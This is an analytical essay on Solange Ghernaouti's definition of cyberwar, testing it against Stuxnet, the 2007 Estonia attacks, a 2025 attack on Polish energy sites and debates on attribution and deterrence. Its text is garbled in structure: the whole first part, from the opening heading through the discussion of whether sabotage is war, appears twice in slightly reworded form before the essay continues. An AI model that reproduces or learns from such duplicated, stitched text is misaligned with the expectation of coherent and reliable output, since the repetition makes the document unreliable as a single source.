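# Solange Ghernaouti on cyberwar: Stuxnet, Ukraine and Swiss neutrality

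## What Ghernaouti means by cyberwar, and why Stuxnet matters to it

Solange Ghernaouti (born 1958) is a French-Swiss computer scientist and one of the best-known commentators on cybersecurity in French-speaking Switzerland. *A pioneer of cyberspace* (Brocard, 2017) recounts that she took her doctorate in computing and telecommunications in Paris in 1986 and designed networks before she specialised in securing them. In 1987 she joined HEC Lausanne, the University of Lausanne's business faculty. She was its first woman professor and left after 37 years, with an honorary lecture on 3 December 2024, according to the university's *Solange Ghernaouti honored* (2024). She has directed a research team there, the Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group. Hackers broke into the group's website in 2015. Her book closest to the subject of war is *Cyberpower: Crime, Conflict and Security in Cyberspace*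 (2013).

Most people in the region know her from the news. She has kept a blog at the newspaper Le Temps since 2018, writes for the business press and gives interviews to the public news service swissinfo. The broadcaster RTS also asks her to comment on breaking news. For instance, Avis d'experts' *Swiss Scientific Computing Center shut down by cyberattack* (2020) records her appearance on the lunchtime news in May 2020, after a cyberattack had stopped the national supercomputing centre in Lugano. Much of this work concerns crime. Her fullest account of war is an article she published in October 2011, which relies on a few terms that need defining first.

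A cyberattack deliberately uses computer systems to spy on, disrupt, alter or destroy data, machines or services. Cyberwar (*cyberguerre*) means cyberattacks by or for a state that count as acts of war, but people disagree about which attacks qualify. International law does not expressly define the word, as the jurist Nils Melzer notes in *Faire face aux cyberconflits*, a collection from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without, such as electricity, water, hospitals and air traffic control.

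### The 2011 account

In *Menaces, conflits dans le cyberespace et cyberpouvoir*, an article for a French review aimed at corporate security directors, Ghernaouti (2011) starts from the usual measure of war, which is how many combatants it kills or wounds and how much it destroys on the enemy's side. She then lists cyberattacks that "could be considered" acts of war. They include jamming communications, attacking the systems that control air traffic, pipelines or gas distribution, and attacking factories whose products the economy depends on, such as industrial chemicals. She does not explain how the list follows from the measure, but she seems to judge the attacks by their effects. Tampering with air traffic control, for example, could kill airline passengers by causing a collision, just as a missile could by hitting their plane.

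Her second condition is that a state is behind the attack. She classes cyberattacks as major when they hit the control systems of critical infrastructure and harm a country's society and national security. When a state orders such attacks, they can be part of a strategy of computer warfare, whether to attack, intimidate or retaliate.

Her own examples don't fit this definition well. She cites Russia against Estonia, and Israel against some of its neighbours. The Estonian case of 2007 was a wave of denial-of-service attacks, which flood websites with traffic until users cannot reach them. It killed nobody and wrecked no machines. If Russia ordered it, the case meets her criterion of sponsorship but not that of consequences, unless a few days of paralysed websites count as destruction. Jamming, the first item on her list, has the same problem. She gives no threshold, in lives or in damage,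 and her definition depends heavily on the conditional verb.

In the article's best-known phrase, Ghernaouti calls cyberwar waged apart from conventional military action "hypocrite et indirecte" (hypocritical and indirect), although she writes that it can seem less dirty than a real war at first sight. Armed forces no longer have to meet, nobody has to cross a border to invade, and the cyberwarrior hides behind technical, human and geographical intermediaries. She adds that attacks on the systems she lists would spare civilians no more than Hiroshima did, or than most present conflicts do. This is hard to defend as a comparison of scale, and she concedes later in the article that the massive scenarios had not yet fully materialised. The narrower point that civilians would suffer is easier to defend, because they fly in the aircraft and heat their homes with the gas, so an attack on those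 systems reaches them first.

Ghernaouti distinguishes cyberwar from espionage, crime and terrorism by its purpose and sponsor, not by its techniques. She says that mercenaries paid by a state use the same tools as criminals and usually learn their trade by committing crimes against civilian targets. Criminals want money, and *L'économie souterraine induite du cybercrime* (Ghernaouti-Hélie, 2009), a newspaper article published under the double name she then used, described malicious programs as increasingly directed at financial gain. Spies want information, and she calls a foreign government's theft of Pentagon files a hostile act without calling it war. She does not define terrorism, and mentions terrorists only in a list of possible culprits.

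Around 2012, in swissinfo.ch's *E-viruses up the ante in economic battles*, Ghernaouti described a disgruntled employee of an Australian water treatment plant who took over its computer system and diverted contaminated water into a river. The attack hit critical infrastructure and did physical harm, but no state was involved, so by the logic of her 2011 article it was a crime. If a foreign army had sent the same commands, she could have called it an act of war. Classifying an attack therefore requires knowing who carried it out, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

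She also uses the word "war" more freely than her criterion allows. The 2011 article mentions an information war, an economic war, a "white-collar war" and a "Code war" that succeeds the Cold War. Two years later, *Le cyberespace*, her article for the Geneva business press, described cyberspace as a worldwide economic and political battlefield. Most of that is competition, spying and propaganda, which a reader has to set aside to understand what she thinks about cyberwar.

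Ghernaouti connects these uses through cyberpower (*cyberpouvoir*), her term for the power that comes from controlling, defending or attacking information infrastructure. In its description of her 2013 book, EPFL Press (2013) includes in cyberpower the ability to respond to cyberattacks and keep systems secure, and applies the term to criminal organisations as well as legitimate ones. Crime, terrorism, conflict and cyberwar are all ways of using it. A bank, a gang or a search engine can hold cyberpower without going to war, and a state can lose it in peacetime. In 2011 she wrote that winning or defending this power justifies both passive and active cyberdefence, which she wanted states to build into their national strategies. The idea is vaguer than her criterion for acts of war, but it explains why she treats espionage and industrial theft as strategic matters even when they cause no physical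 destruction.

### How Stuxnet worked

In 2011 Stuxnet was the one obvious case on which to test the criterion. It was a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a Belarusian antivirus company had received a sample in June 2010 from a computer in Iran that kept restarting. The worm's target was almost certainly the enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and, at higher concentrations, for bombs.

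The plant's network was not connected to the internet or any other network, so somebody had to carry the worm in. Baezner and Robin (2018), in *Stuxnet*, a study from ETH Zurich, think a USB stick was the most likely route. Vels (2024), in *Operation Stuxnet*, names Erik van Sabben, an engineer working for the Dutch intelligence service, as the carrier.

Once inside, the worm spread between Windows computers using four "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. One involved USB drives, another involved shared printers, and the other two gave the worm privileges it should not have had on the machine. Genuine security certificates, stolen from two hardware companies, let its components pass as legitimate drivers. The worm then searched for a Siemens program that engineers use to run industrial equipment. By infecting that program's files, it gained control of the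 programmable logic controllers, the small computers that regulate the machines.

Stuxnet began its attack, altering the speed of the centrifuges' rotors, only when its surroundings matched its target. It was built for devices in groups of 164. The centrifuges at Natanz were grouped the same way, which Baezner and Robin doubt was a coincidence. They followed a European design from around 1970 and were fragile enough for an abrupt change of speed to break them. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, describes the metal shaking until it split.

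*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2010), an analysis for the antivirus firm Symantec, found that Stuxnet's makers meant to reprogram the controllers and hide the changes from the people running the plant. To hide them, they wrote the first known rootkit (a program that conceals other code) for controllers of this kind. While the centrifuges were breaking, the operators at Natanz saw normal readings recorded weeks earlier. According to Aanonsen, the management concluded that human error had caused the damage.

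The extent of the damage is less certain. Aanonsen gives an estimate of over a thousand centrifuges destroyed. Morton, in a chapter of the cyber-conflict history *A Fierce Domain*, writes that nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 were made unusable and judges that the worm did not cripple enrichment. EBSCO's *Stuxnet (Computer Virus)* notes that Iran admitted limited problems, while its officials denied any significant effect on the programme. Iran also halted enrichment at Natanz in November 2010 without giving a reason, perhaps to clean its machines. Only the Iranians could have counted the damaged centrifuges, and they had good reason to understate the number. The best available figure seems to be a loss of around a tenth of the centrifuges.

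Evidence of who made Stuxnet took longer to emerge. In October 2010 the American security specialist Bruce Schneier was still calling the story of a US or Israeli attack on the Bushehr power station "almost entirely speculation" in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus* (Schneier, 2010). By January 2011 the New York Times was pointing to both countries, in reporting relayed by *More Stuxnet News* (Schneier, 2011). Firmer evidence came in June 2012, when the New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) cited participants in the programme, who said that the two states had developed the worm in an operation code-named Olympic Games, begun under President Bush and accelerated by President Obama. AFP (2019) reported that both governments were still refusing to acknowledge it.

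Ghernaouti's article appeared after the first press reports on Stuxnet and before the insiders' account. She gives the worm half a sentence and a footnote. She writes that not every cyberattack amounts to terrorism or to war between states, but that the internet brings new risks because it sometimes becomes an "outil de destruction" (a tool of destruction), as it did with Stuxnet. In the footnote, she adds that the worm targeted industrial control systems, found notably in nuclear installations, and did particular harm to Iran's. She does not say who was behind it. She mentions Israel and "some of its neighbours" later in the article, but Iran does not border Israel, so it would be rash to read this as a hint about who made the worm.

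Ghernaouti also mentions Stuxnet under actions meant to harm a state, before the passage on cyberwar begins, and in a sentence where she first warns against calling everything war. Her description of the worm is slightly inaccurate, since the internet could not have carried it across the last gap into Natanz. In her later comments in the Swiss press, she expresses the same worry without using Stuxnet as an example. In the swissinfo interview around 2012, the journalist brings up Stuxnet, while Ghernaouti talks about hospitals, power stations and water supplies. In her 2013 article, she warns that attacks on control systems such as those for water treatment can endanger human life, again without mentioning Stuxnet.

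### Is sabotage without deaths an act of war?

French-speaking specialists were arguing about the word before she wrote. *La cyberguerre* (Arpagian, 2010) sums up the objection that war commonly means armed forces confronting each other, with human lives potentially at stake. Arpagian keeps the word because the public understands it easily, which doesn't answer the objection, and suggests that "cyberguerrilla" would often be more accurate. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer rejects the word, writing that calling the attack on Estonia a war insults the victims of Russia's real wars in Chechnya and Georgia.

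The political scientist Thomas Rid made the best-known academic case for this objection in a 2012 article and a 2013 book, both titled *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Rid takes three features of an act of war from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war: it is at least potentially violent, it is a means of making an opponent comply, and it serves a political purpose. He argued that no known cyberattack had all three, and that what people called cyberwar was really sabotage, espionage or subversion, all far older than computers. According to Aanonsen, work by Rid and other scholars has since led strategic studies to regard a "cyber Pearl Harbour" as much less realistic than people feared after 2010.

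Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, had the same doubt. In *Computer viruses*, a swissinfo.ch interview piece from the time of a 2013 row over Chinese hacking, she called talk of cyberwar an exaggeration. She said cyberattacks had so far meant spying and, in rare cases, sabotage, whereas "war" in international law required major destruction. She didn't think Stuxnet was war, but she said it was the first program able to cause significant physical damage and proved that such attacks were possible.

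Ghernaouti's definition can partly answer this. She counts destruction as well as casualties, so a cyberattack need not kill anyone to qualify. There is a good argument for including destruction. Israel was pressing for a strike on Natanz, according to Aanonsen, and Washington turned to the worm as a third option between bombing and diplomacy. If aircraft had destroyed the same thousand centrifuges while the halls were empty, few people would have hesitated to call the raid an act of war. If the result is what matters, it is odd to classify the same damage differently because a worm caused it. In a 2017 interview, the French strategist Jean-Louis Gergorin went further and included sabotage in cyberwar outright.

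Rid and his fellow sceptics reply that an air raid puts pilots, guards and technicians at risk and signals that more may follow, whereas Stuxnet's makers wanted the Iranians to blame their own staff. It is difficult to coerce an opponent with an act the opponent is not supposed to notice. I think the sceptics are right on this point about Stuxnet, whatever one makes of their general thesis.

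## What Ghernaouti means by cyberwar, and why Stuxnet matters to it

Solange Ghernaouti (born 1958) is a French-Swiss computer scientist and a prominent commentator on cybersecurity in French-speaking Switzerland. She took her doctorate in computing and telecommunications in Paris in 1986 and designed networks before specialising in their security (Brocard, *A pioneer of cyberspace*, 2017). In 1987 she joined HEC Lausanne, the University of Lausanne's business faculty. She was its first woman professor and left after 37 years, with an honorary lecture on 3 December 2024 (University of Lausanne, *Solange Ghernaouti honored*, 2024). She has directed a research team there, the Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group, whose website hackers broke into in 2015. Her book most closely related to war is *Cyberpower: Crime, Conflict and Security in Cyberspace* (2013).

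Most people in the region know her from the news. She has kept a blog at the newspaper Le Temps since 2018, writes for the business press and gives interviews to the public news service swissinfo. The broadcaster RTS also interviews her about breaking news. In May 2020 she appeared on its lunchtime news after a cyberattack stopped the national supercomputing centre in Lugano (Avis d'experts, *Swiss Scientific Computing Center shut down by cyberattack*, 2020). Much of this work concerns crime. Her fullest account of war is an October 2011 article, which relies on a few terms that need defining first.

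A cyberattack deliberately uses computer systems to spy on, disrupt, alter or destroy data, machines or services. Cyberwar (*cyberguerre*) means cyberattacks by or for a state that count as acts of war, though people disagree about which attacks qualify. International law does not expressly define the word, as the jurist Nils Melzer notes in *Faire face aux cyberconflits*, a collection from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without, such as electricity, water, hospitals and air traffic control.

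### The 2011 account

In *Menaces, conflits dans le cyberespace et cyberpouvoir*, an article for a French review aimed at corporate security directors, Ghernaouti (2011) starts from the usual measure of war, which is how many combatants it kills or wounds and how much it destroys on the enemy's side. She then lists cyberattacks that "could be considered" acts of war, including jamming communications, attacking the systems that control air traffic, pipelines or gas distribution, and attacking factories whose products the economy depends on, such as industrial chemicals. She does not explain how she gets from the measure to the list, but she seems to judge cyberattacks by their effects. Tampering with air traffic control, for example, could make two airliners collide and kill their passengers, just as a missile could.

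Her second condition is that a state must be behind the attack. She classes cyberattacks as major when they hit the control systems of critical infrastructure and harm a country's society and national security. When a state orders such attacks, they can be part of a strategy of computer warfare, whether to attack, intimidate or retaliate.

Her own examples, Russia against Estonia and Israel against some of its neighbours, do not fit this definition easily. The Estonian case of 2007 was a wave of denial-of-service attacks, which flood websites with traffic until users cannot reach them. It killed nobody and wrecked no machines. If Russia ordered it, the case meets her test of sponsorship but not her test of consequences, unless a few days without online services count as destruction. Jamming, the first item on her list, has the same problem. She gives no threshold, in lives or in damage, and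 her definition depends heavily on its conditional verb.

Ghernaouti writes that cyberwar can at first seem less dirty than a real war, but that, considered apart from conventional military action, it is "hypocrite et indirecte", hypocritical and indirect. Armed forces no longer have to meet, and nobody has to cross a border to invade. The cyberwarrior hides behind technical, human and geographical intermediaries. She argues that attacks on the systems she lists would spare civilians no more than Hiroshima did, or than most present conflicts do. The comparison with Hiroshima is hard to defend on scale, and she concedes later in the article that the massive scenarios had not yet fully materialised. Her narrower point that civilians would not be spared holds up better, because they fly in the aircraft and heat their homes with the gas, and would be the first affected by an attack on those systems.

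In Ghernaouti's account, purpose and sponsor, rather than technique, separate cyberwar from espionage, crime and terrorism. She says cybermercenaries use the same tools as criminals and usually learn their trade by committing crimes against civilian targets. Criminals want money. *L'économie souterraine induite du cybercrime* (Ghernaouti-Hélie, 2009), a newspaper article published under the double name she then used, described malicious programs as now aimed at financial gain. Spies want information, and she calls a foreign government's theft of Pentagon files a hostile act but does not call it war. She does not define terrorism, and mentions terrorists only in a list of possible culprits.

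Around 2012, in swissinfo.ch's *E-viruses up the ante in economic battles*, Ghernaouti described how a disgruntled employee of an Australian water treatment plant took over its computer system and diverted contaminated water into a river. The target was critical infrastructure and the harm was physical, but no state was involved, so by the logic of her 2011 article this was a crime. If a foreign army had sent the same commands, she could have called it an act of war. Classifying an attack therefore requires knowing who did it, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

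She also uses the word "war" more freely than her criterion allows. The 2011 article refers to an information war, an economic war, a "white-collar war" and a "Code war" that succeeds the Cold War. Two years later, *Le cyberespace*, her article for the Geneva business press, described cyberspace as a global economic and political battlefield. Most of that is competition, spying and propaganda, which readers have to set aside to understand what she thinks about cyberwar.

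Ghernaouti connects these uses through cyberpower (*cyberpouvoir*), her term for the power that comes from controlling, defending or attacking information infrastructure. The publisher of her 2013 book, EPFL Press (2013), includes the ability to respond to cyberattacks and keep systems secure, and applies the term to criminal organisations as well as legitimate ones. Crime, terrorism, conflict and cyberwar are all ways of using cyberpower. A bank or a gang can hold it without going to war, and a state can lose it in peacetime. In 2011 she wrote that winning or defending this power justifies both passive and active cyberdefence, which she wanted states to build into their national strategies. The idea is vaguer than her criterion for acts of war, but it explains why she treats espionage and industrial theft as strategic matters even when nothing is physically destroyed.

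### How Stuxnet worked

In 2011 the one obvious case for testing the criterion was Stuxnet, a worm, meaning a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. A Belarusian antivirus company had received a sample in June 2010 from a computer in Iran that kept restarting. The worm's target was almost certainly the enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and, at higher concentrations, for bombs.

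The plant's network was not connected to the internet or any other network, so somebody had to carry the worm in. Baezner and Robin (2018), in *Stuxnet*, a study from the technical university ETH Zurich, think it most likely came in on a USB stick. Vels (2024), in *Operation Stuxnet*, identifies the carrier as Erik van Sabben, an engineer working for the Dutch intelligence service.

Inside, the worm spread between Windows computers through four "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. One concerned USB drives and another shared printers; the other two gave the worm unauthorized privileges on the computer. It also carried valid security certificates, stolen from two hardware companies, which let its components pass as legitimate drivers. It then searched for a Siemens program that engineers use to run industrial equipment. It infected that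 program's files and so gained control of the programmable logic controllers, the small computers that regulate the equipment.

Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors only after it found the setup its makers had written it for, devices in groups of 164. The centrifuges at Natanz were grouped the same way, and Baezner and Robin doubt this was a coincidence. The Iranian centrifuges followed a European design from around 1970 and were so fragile that an abrupt change of speed could break them. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, describes the metal shaking until it split.

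*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2010), an analysis for the antivirus firm Symantec, found that the worm's makers meant to reprogram the controllers and hide the changes from the people running the plant. To hide them, they wrote the first known rootkit (a program that conceals other code) for this kind of controller. While the centrifuges were breaking, the operators at Natanz saw normal readings from weeks earlier. According to Aanonsen, the management concluded that human error had caused the damage.

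The extent of the damage is less certain. Aanonsen gives an estimate of over a thousand centrifuges destroyed. Morton, in a chapter of the cyber-conflict history *A Fierce Domain*, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 out of 9,000 and judges that the worm did not cripple enrichment. According to EBSCO's *Stuxnet (Computer Virus)*, Iran admitted limited problems, but its officials denied any significant effect on the programme. Iran also halted enrichment at Natanz in November 2010 without giving a reason, perhaps to clean its machines. Outsiders had to estimate the losses, which the Iranian government had good reason to play down. Around a tenth of the machines looks like the best available figure.

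It took longer to establish who had made Stuxnet. In *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, published in October 2010, the American security specialist Bruce Schneier (2010) still called the story of a US or Israeli attack "almost entirely speculation". The version he discussed had a different target, the power station at Bushehr. By January 2011 the New York Times was pointing to both countries, as Schneier (2011) noted in *More Stuxnet News*. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) provided firmer evidence, drawing on participants in the programme. The two states had developed the worm as part of an operation code-named Olympic Games, which began under President Bush and which President Obama accelerated. Both governments were still refusing to acknowledge it in 2019 (AFP, 2019).

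Ghernaouti's article appeared between the first press reports on Stuxnet and the insiders' account, and it discusses the worm only in half a sentence and a footnote. She writes that not every cyberattack is terrorism or war between states, but that the internet creates new risks because it sometimes becomes an "outil de destruction" (tool of destruction), as it did with Stuxnet. In the footnote, she adds that the worm targeted industrial control systems, found notably in nuclear installations, and particularly harmed Iran's. She does not say who made it. She mentions Israel and "some of its neighbours" in a later passage, but Iran does not border Israel, so it would be rash to read this as a hint about the worm's origin.

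Ghernaouti mentions Stuxnet when discussing actions meant to harm a state, before the passage on cyberwar begins, and the first half of the same sentence warns against calling everything war. Her wording also describes the worm slightly inaccurately, since the internet could not have carried it across the last gap into Natanz. She raises the same worry in two later pieces in the Swiss press, but does not mention Stuxnet herself in either. In the swissinfo interview, the journalist brings it up, and Ghernaouti talks about hospitals, power stations and water supplies. Her 2013 article warns that attacks on control systems such as those for water treatment can endanger human life.

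### Is sabotage without deaths an act of war?

French-speaking specialists were already arguing about the word "cyberwar" before Ghernaouti wrote. In *La cyberguerre*, Arpagian (2010) sums up the objection that war commonly means armed forces confronting each other, with human lives potentially at stake. Arpagian keeps the word because the public understands it easily, which doesn't answer the objection, and suggests that "cyberguerrilla" would be more accurate. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer rejects the word, writing that to call the attack on Estonia a war insults the victims of Russia's real wars in Chechnya and Georgia.

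The political scientist Thomas Rid made the best-known academic case for this objection in a 2012 article and a 2013 book, both titled *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Drawing on the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz, Rid held that an act of war is at least potentially violent, is a means of compelling an opponent, and serves a political purpose. He argued that no known cyberattack had all three features, and that what people called cyberwar was sabotage, espionage or subversion, all far older than computers. Aanonsen cites Rid among the scholars behind the present view in strategic studies that a "cyber Pearl Harbour" was much less realistic than people feared after 2010.

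Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, raised the same doubt in Switzerland. In swissinfo.ch's *Computer viruses*, a piece about a dispute between Washington and Beijing over hacking, she called talk of cyberwar an exaggeration. Cyberattacks had so far meant spying and, in rare cases, sabotage, she said, whereas "war" in international law required major destruction. She said Stuxnet was the first program able to cause significant physical damage and proved that such attacks were possible, but she didn't think this amounted to war.

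Ghernaouti's definition partly addresses this, because she counts destruction as well as casualties, so a cyberattack need not kill anyone to qualify. That is reasonable. Israel was pressing for a strike on Natanz, according to Aanonsen, and Washington turned to the worm as a third option between bombing and diplomacy. If aircraft had destroyed the same thousand centrifuges while the halls were empty, few people would have hesitated to call the raid an act of war. If the result is what matters, it is odd to call the attack something else because it was carried out with software. The French strategist Jean-Louis Gergorin went further in a 2017 interview and included sabotage in cyberwar outright.

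A sceptic can reply that an air raid endangers pilots, guards and technicians, and that everyone knows more raids may follow. Stuxnet's makers hid their work so well that the Iranians blamed their own staff. It is difficult to coerce an opponent with an act that the opponent is never supposed to notice, so the sceptics seem to be right about Stuxnet, whether or not their general thesis holds.

Stuxnet is a mixed case under Ghernaouti's two conditions. It destroyed machinery, but no injuries have been reported. It worked through industrial control systems, which is how she imagined an attack on a pipeline or a chemical plant, but no Iranian household lost heat or light when the centrifuges failed. Harm to national security is easier to argue, given the nuclear programme's importance to the Iranian state. Her prediction about civilians did not come true in this case. About 40% of the infected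 computers were outside Iran, but the worm was built to break one kind of machine in one plant. The description "hypocritical and indirect" fits Stuxnet almost perfectly, including the false readings on the operators' screens.

So on a broad reading of "destruction" she could call Stuxnet an act of war, though "sabotage by a state" fits it better. Her criterion sets no threshold, so it allows either description. Even on the broad reading, Stuxnet was an act of war only if a state was behind it, and in October 2011 nobody outside the operation could be sure of that. Eight months later, people who had taken part in the operation confirmed it to a newspaper.

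## Attribution, deterrence and escalation

Ghernaouti's definition of cyberwar depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out a cyberattack and who ordered it. In her 2011 article, she argues that attribution is hard. This difficulty is also a problem for her account of deterrence.

### Why a state's responsibility is hard to prove

Her argument begins with the intermediaries that hide the cyberwarrior. She gives no example, but an attacker in one country could take over a computer in a second country and use it to reach a target in a third. Investigators who traced the traffic back would find a machine whose owner knew nothing about the attack, perhaps in a country whose government wouldn't help them.

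A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, often thousands of them, that somebody controls remotely. Ghernaouti compares a botnet run by or for an army to infiltrated soldiers taking orders from afar. She adds that anyone can find infected computers, malicious programs and skilled people online, so a powerful attack need not come from a powerful organisation.

States can also pay mercenaries, who share tools with criminals, so their code may look the same whether or not a government paid for it. She concludes that it is hard to attribute acts of computer war to a state or prove that it was directly or indirectly responsible. She asks how anyone could tell terrorists, lone individuals, organised crime, mercenaries and armed forces apart, but does not answer.

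Ghernaouti rightly calls attribution "difficult" rather than "impossible", but her premises all concern the traces an attack leaves on machines. An intelligence service with an informer among the attackers, or access to their messages, can learn who gave the order without following any traffic. She says in the same article that the military is much better than civilians at intelligence work and has moved into cyberspace to do it, but she doesn't apply this point to attribution, where it matters a great deal.

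### Estonia in 2007

Ricou (2016) recounts in *Analyse d'une guerre sur Internet* that in April 2007 the Estonian government decided to move the Bronze Soldier, a statue representing the Red Army's liberation of the country from the Nazis in 1944. Many Estonians saw it as a monument to Soviet occupation, while many of the country's Russian speakers were attached to it. Riots broke out in Tallinn, followed by denial-of-service attacks on government sites, banks and political parties. *Estonie* (2025), a note from IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, describes the country as paralysed for several weeks. That is probably too strong, since the attacks came in waves over about three weeks and services recovered in between.

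IRSEM infers that only a state could have mounted an attack of such force, and notes that suspicion fell heavily on Russia. The inference is weak because, as Ghernaouti points out, botnets are for sale. In *Cyberspace and National Security* (2014), a collection from the Israeli research institute INSS, Cilluffo, Cardash and Salmoiraghi mention that criminals rented out the Conficker botnet, which had about 1.7 million computers. They also cite a finding that many of the attacks on Estonia came from Russia, but this indicates where the machines and perhaps the people were, not who gave the order.

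Estonian courts convicted one person, a student in Estonia fined for attacking the website of the prime minister's party. An activist in Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, later said that he and some friends had taken part in the attacks. Russia's refusal to help Estonian prosecutors is suspicious, but it doesn't prove who organised them.

So when Ghernaouti offers "La Russie contre l'Estonie" as an example, with no source and no "allegedly", she goes further than her own caution allows. Most readers will take it as an accusation, though the sentence before it opens with "if" and perhaps she only meant to illustrate an attack ordered by a state. A better description of the case is in her passage on "cyberpatriots", who flood sites hostile to their cause in attacks that others often steer and exploit. The Russian authorities may have encouraged such people or simply let them act, and the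 public evidence shows little more than that.

### How governments name an attacker today

Governments now publicly accuse each other of cyberattacks fairly often. In a recent Polish case, one can distinguish the technical evidence, the intelligence and the political decision to speak publicly.

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. At the farms' grid connections, the attackers damaged controllers and deleted system files. Operators lost remote contact with the sites, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, after a long infiltration, the attackers launched a wiper, malicious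 software that erases data to disable computers, but the plant's security software blocked it.

CERT Polska compared the hacked servers, routers and traffic patterns with those of earlier campaigns and found a high degree of overlap with a group that the equipment maker Cisco calls Static Tundra. The security firm ESET (2026) attributed the attack to a different group, Sandworm, with medium confidence, based on the malicious code and the attackers' methods. CERT Polska had also noticed the resemblance to Sandworm's tools but judged it too slight for a firm attribution, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. Both analyses therefore point to Russia but to different agencies, since Western governments place Static Tundra in the FSB, Russia's security service, and Sandworm in the GRU, its military intelligence service.

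Tracing a group of hackers to an office in Moscow usually takes intelligence, and governments publish little of it. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) distinguishes "imputation", the work of a centre that brings together the cybersecurity agency, the intelligence services and the armed forces' cyber command, from "attribution", the ministry's public announcement that follows.

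On 13 July 2026, more than six months after the attack on Poland, the EU and Britain both attributed it to the FSB's 16th Centre. *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's statement on behalf of its members, also announced sanctions on nine people and four organisations for Russian cyber activities more widely. Neither it nor the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* sets out the evidence for the Polish case. The British statement warns that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska's technical report, a better starting point for understanding what happened, describes a threat to heating and says power production was never affected.

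Governments also have to agree to attribute an attack publicly. The EU designed its sanctions system so that members could attribute and respond to attacks together, but the London institute Chatham House finds that they have underused it because consensus is hard to reach. The accused can also deny responsibility. When Romania's intelligence service blamed a Russian-linked group in November 2026 for an attack on a government body, Russia's embassy replied that Romania had provided no evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Romania Attributes 2025 Government Cyberattack to Russian-Linked Turla* (2026).

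Ghernaouti was right about the mercenaries. According to the UK government, a GRU unit worked with cybercriminals and with the company IMPULS to recruit hackers from Russian universities. But Britain could name the unit, the company and several of the people, so using them did not hide the GRU's role permanently. Her argument is stronger on speed and proof, because attribution can take months and often rests on evidence that outsiders can't check.

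### Why massive cyberwar had not happened

In 2011 Ghernaouti thought massive cyberattacks were possible, so she had to explain why nobody had launched one. Her main answer is cyberdeterrence (*cyberdissuasion*), preventing a cyberattack by making the attacker expect a reply or a loss that outweighs the gain. She writes that states can answer cyberwar with cyberwar and that this neutralises them as nuclear deterrence does, but she immediately calls the analogy exaggerated. The one difference she points out is the number of states that might be able to launch a massive attack or counter-attack.

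That number is a real difficulty. Iasiello, in a sceptical article on cyberdeterrence, contrasts the handful of states that have shown they can build nuclear weapons with the more than 140 countries that have or are developing cyber weapons, and adds criminals and hacktivists (people who carry out cyberattacks for a political cause). Other differences between nuclear and cyber weapons are at least as important. A missile has a launch site, so its target knows whom to hit back. A state can also test a nuclear bomb publicly and keep a working arsenal. If it demonstrates a cyber weapon, software makers can repair the flaw that the weapon depends on, as they did after Stuxnet. This complicates Ghernaouti's claim that the countries ready for massive attacks are those that can demonstrate a powerful offensive force.

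Her other reason is that nobody would benefit from destroying the internet. She imagines an attack on the root servers, the top level of the directory that computers use to turn web addresses into numerical ones. Everyone, including the attacker, depends on the network, so she sees some international will to keep conflict from reaching the point where the internet stops working.

The two reasons rest on different assumptions. Shared dependence can deter even if nobody ever learns who attacked, because an attacker who brings down the internet loses it too. A threat of retaliation works only if the attacker expects to be found out, and she has just argued that proof is hard to obtain. She doesn't remark on this tension. One possible answer is that a government about to retaliate needs less proof than a court, and that a massive attack in the middle of a crisis would have few suspects. That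 seems plausible, but it means attribution is easier in the gravest cases than her general argument suggests.

Shared dependence protects less than Ghernaouti implies. It protects the internet itself but not the things connected to it, so a state could black out an enemy's cities while leaving the root servers alone. Some states also depend on the internet less than others. Ghernaouti writes on the previous page that as states develop, they rely more on information technology and become more vulnerable. A poorer and less connected state would therefore have less to lose.

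The absence of a massive cyberwar by 2011 does not establish that deterrence worked, because states may instead have lacked the ability or a reason to start one.

### Attacks below the threshold of war

Most state cyberattacks are far smaller than the ones Ghernaouti thought deterrence had prevented. In August 2012 a virus infected about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and in 2014 hackers attacked Sony Pictures. American officials blamed Iran for the first attack and North Korea for the second. The United States is much stronger than either country, but that did not deter them. Better attribution would not have solved the problem, because few governments would start a war over an attack on a film studio's computers, and potential attackers know that.

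The law leaves a similar gap. Nihreieva (2025), in *State responsibility for cyberattacks as a use of force*, finds a consensus on highly destructive cyberattacks but no comparable framework for less destructive ones. In the autumn of 2026, somebody attacked the refrigeration units of European supermarkets and spoiled millions of euros' worth of frozen food. Russia came under suspicion and the Kremlin denied involvement, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies It’s Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (2026). The attacker probably needed the internet to reach the refrigeration units, but had no reason to worry that the attack would threaten its survival.

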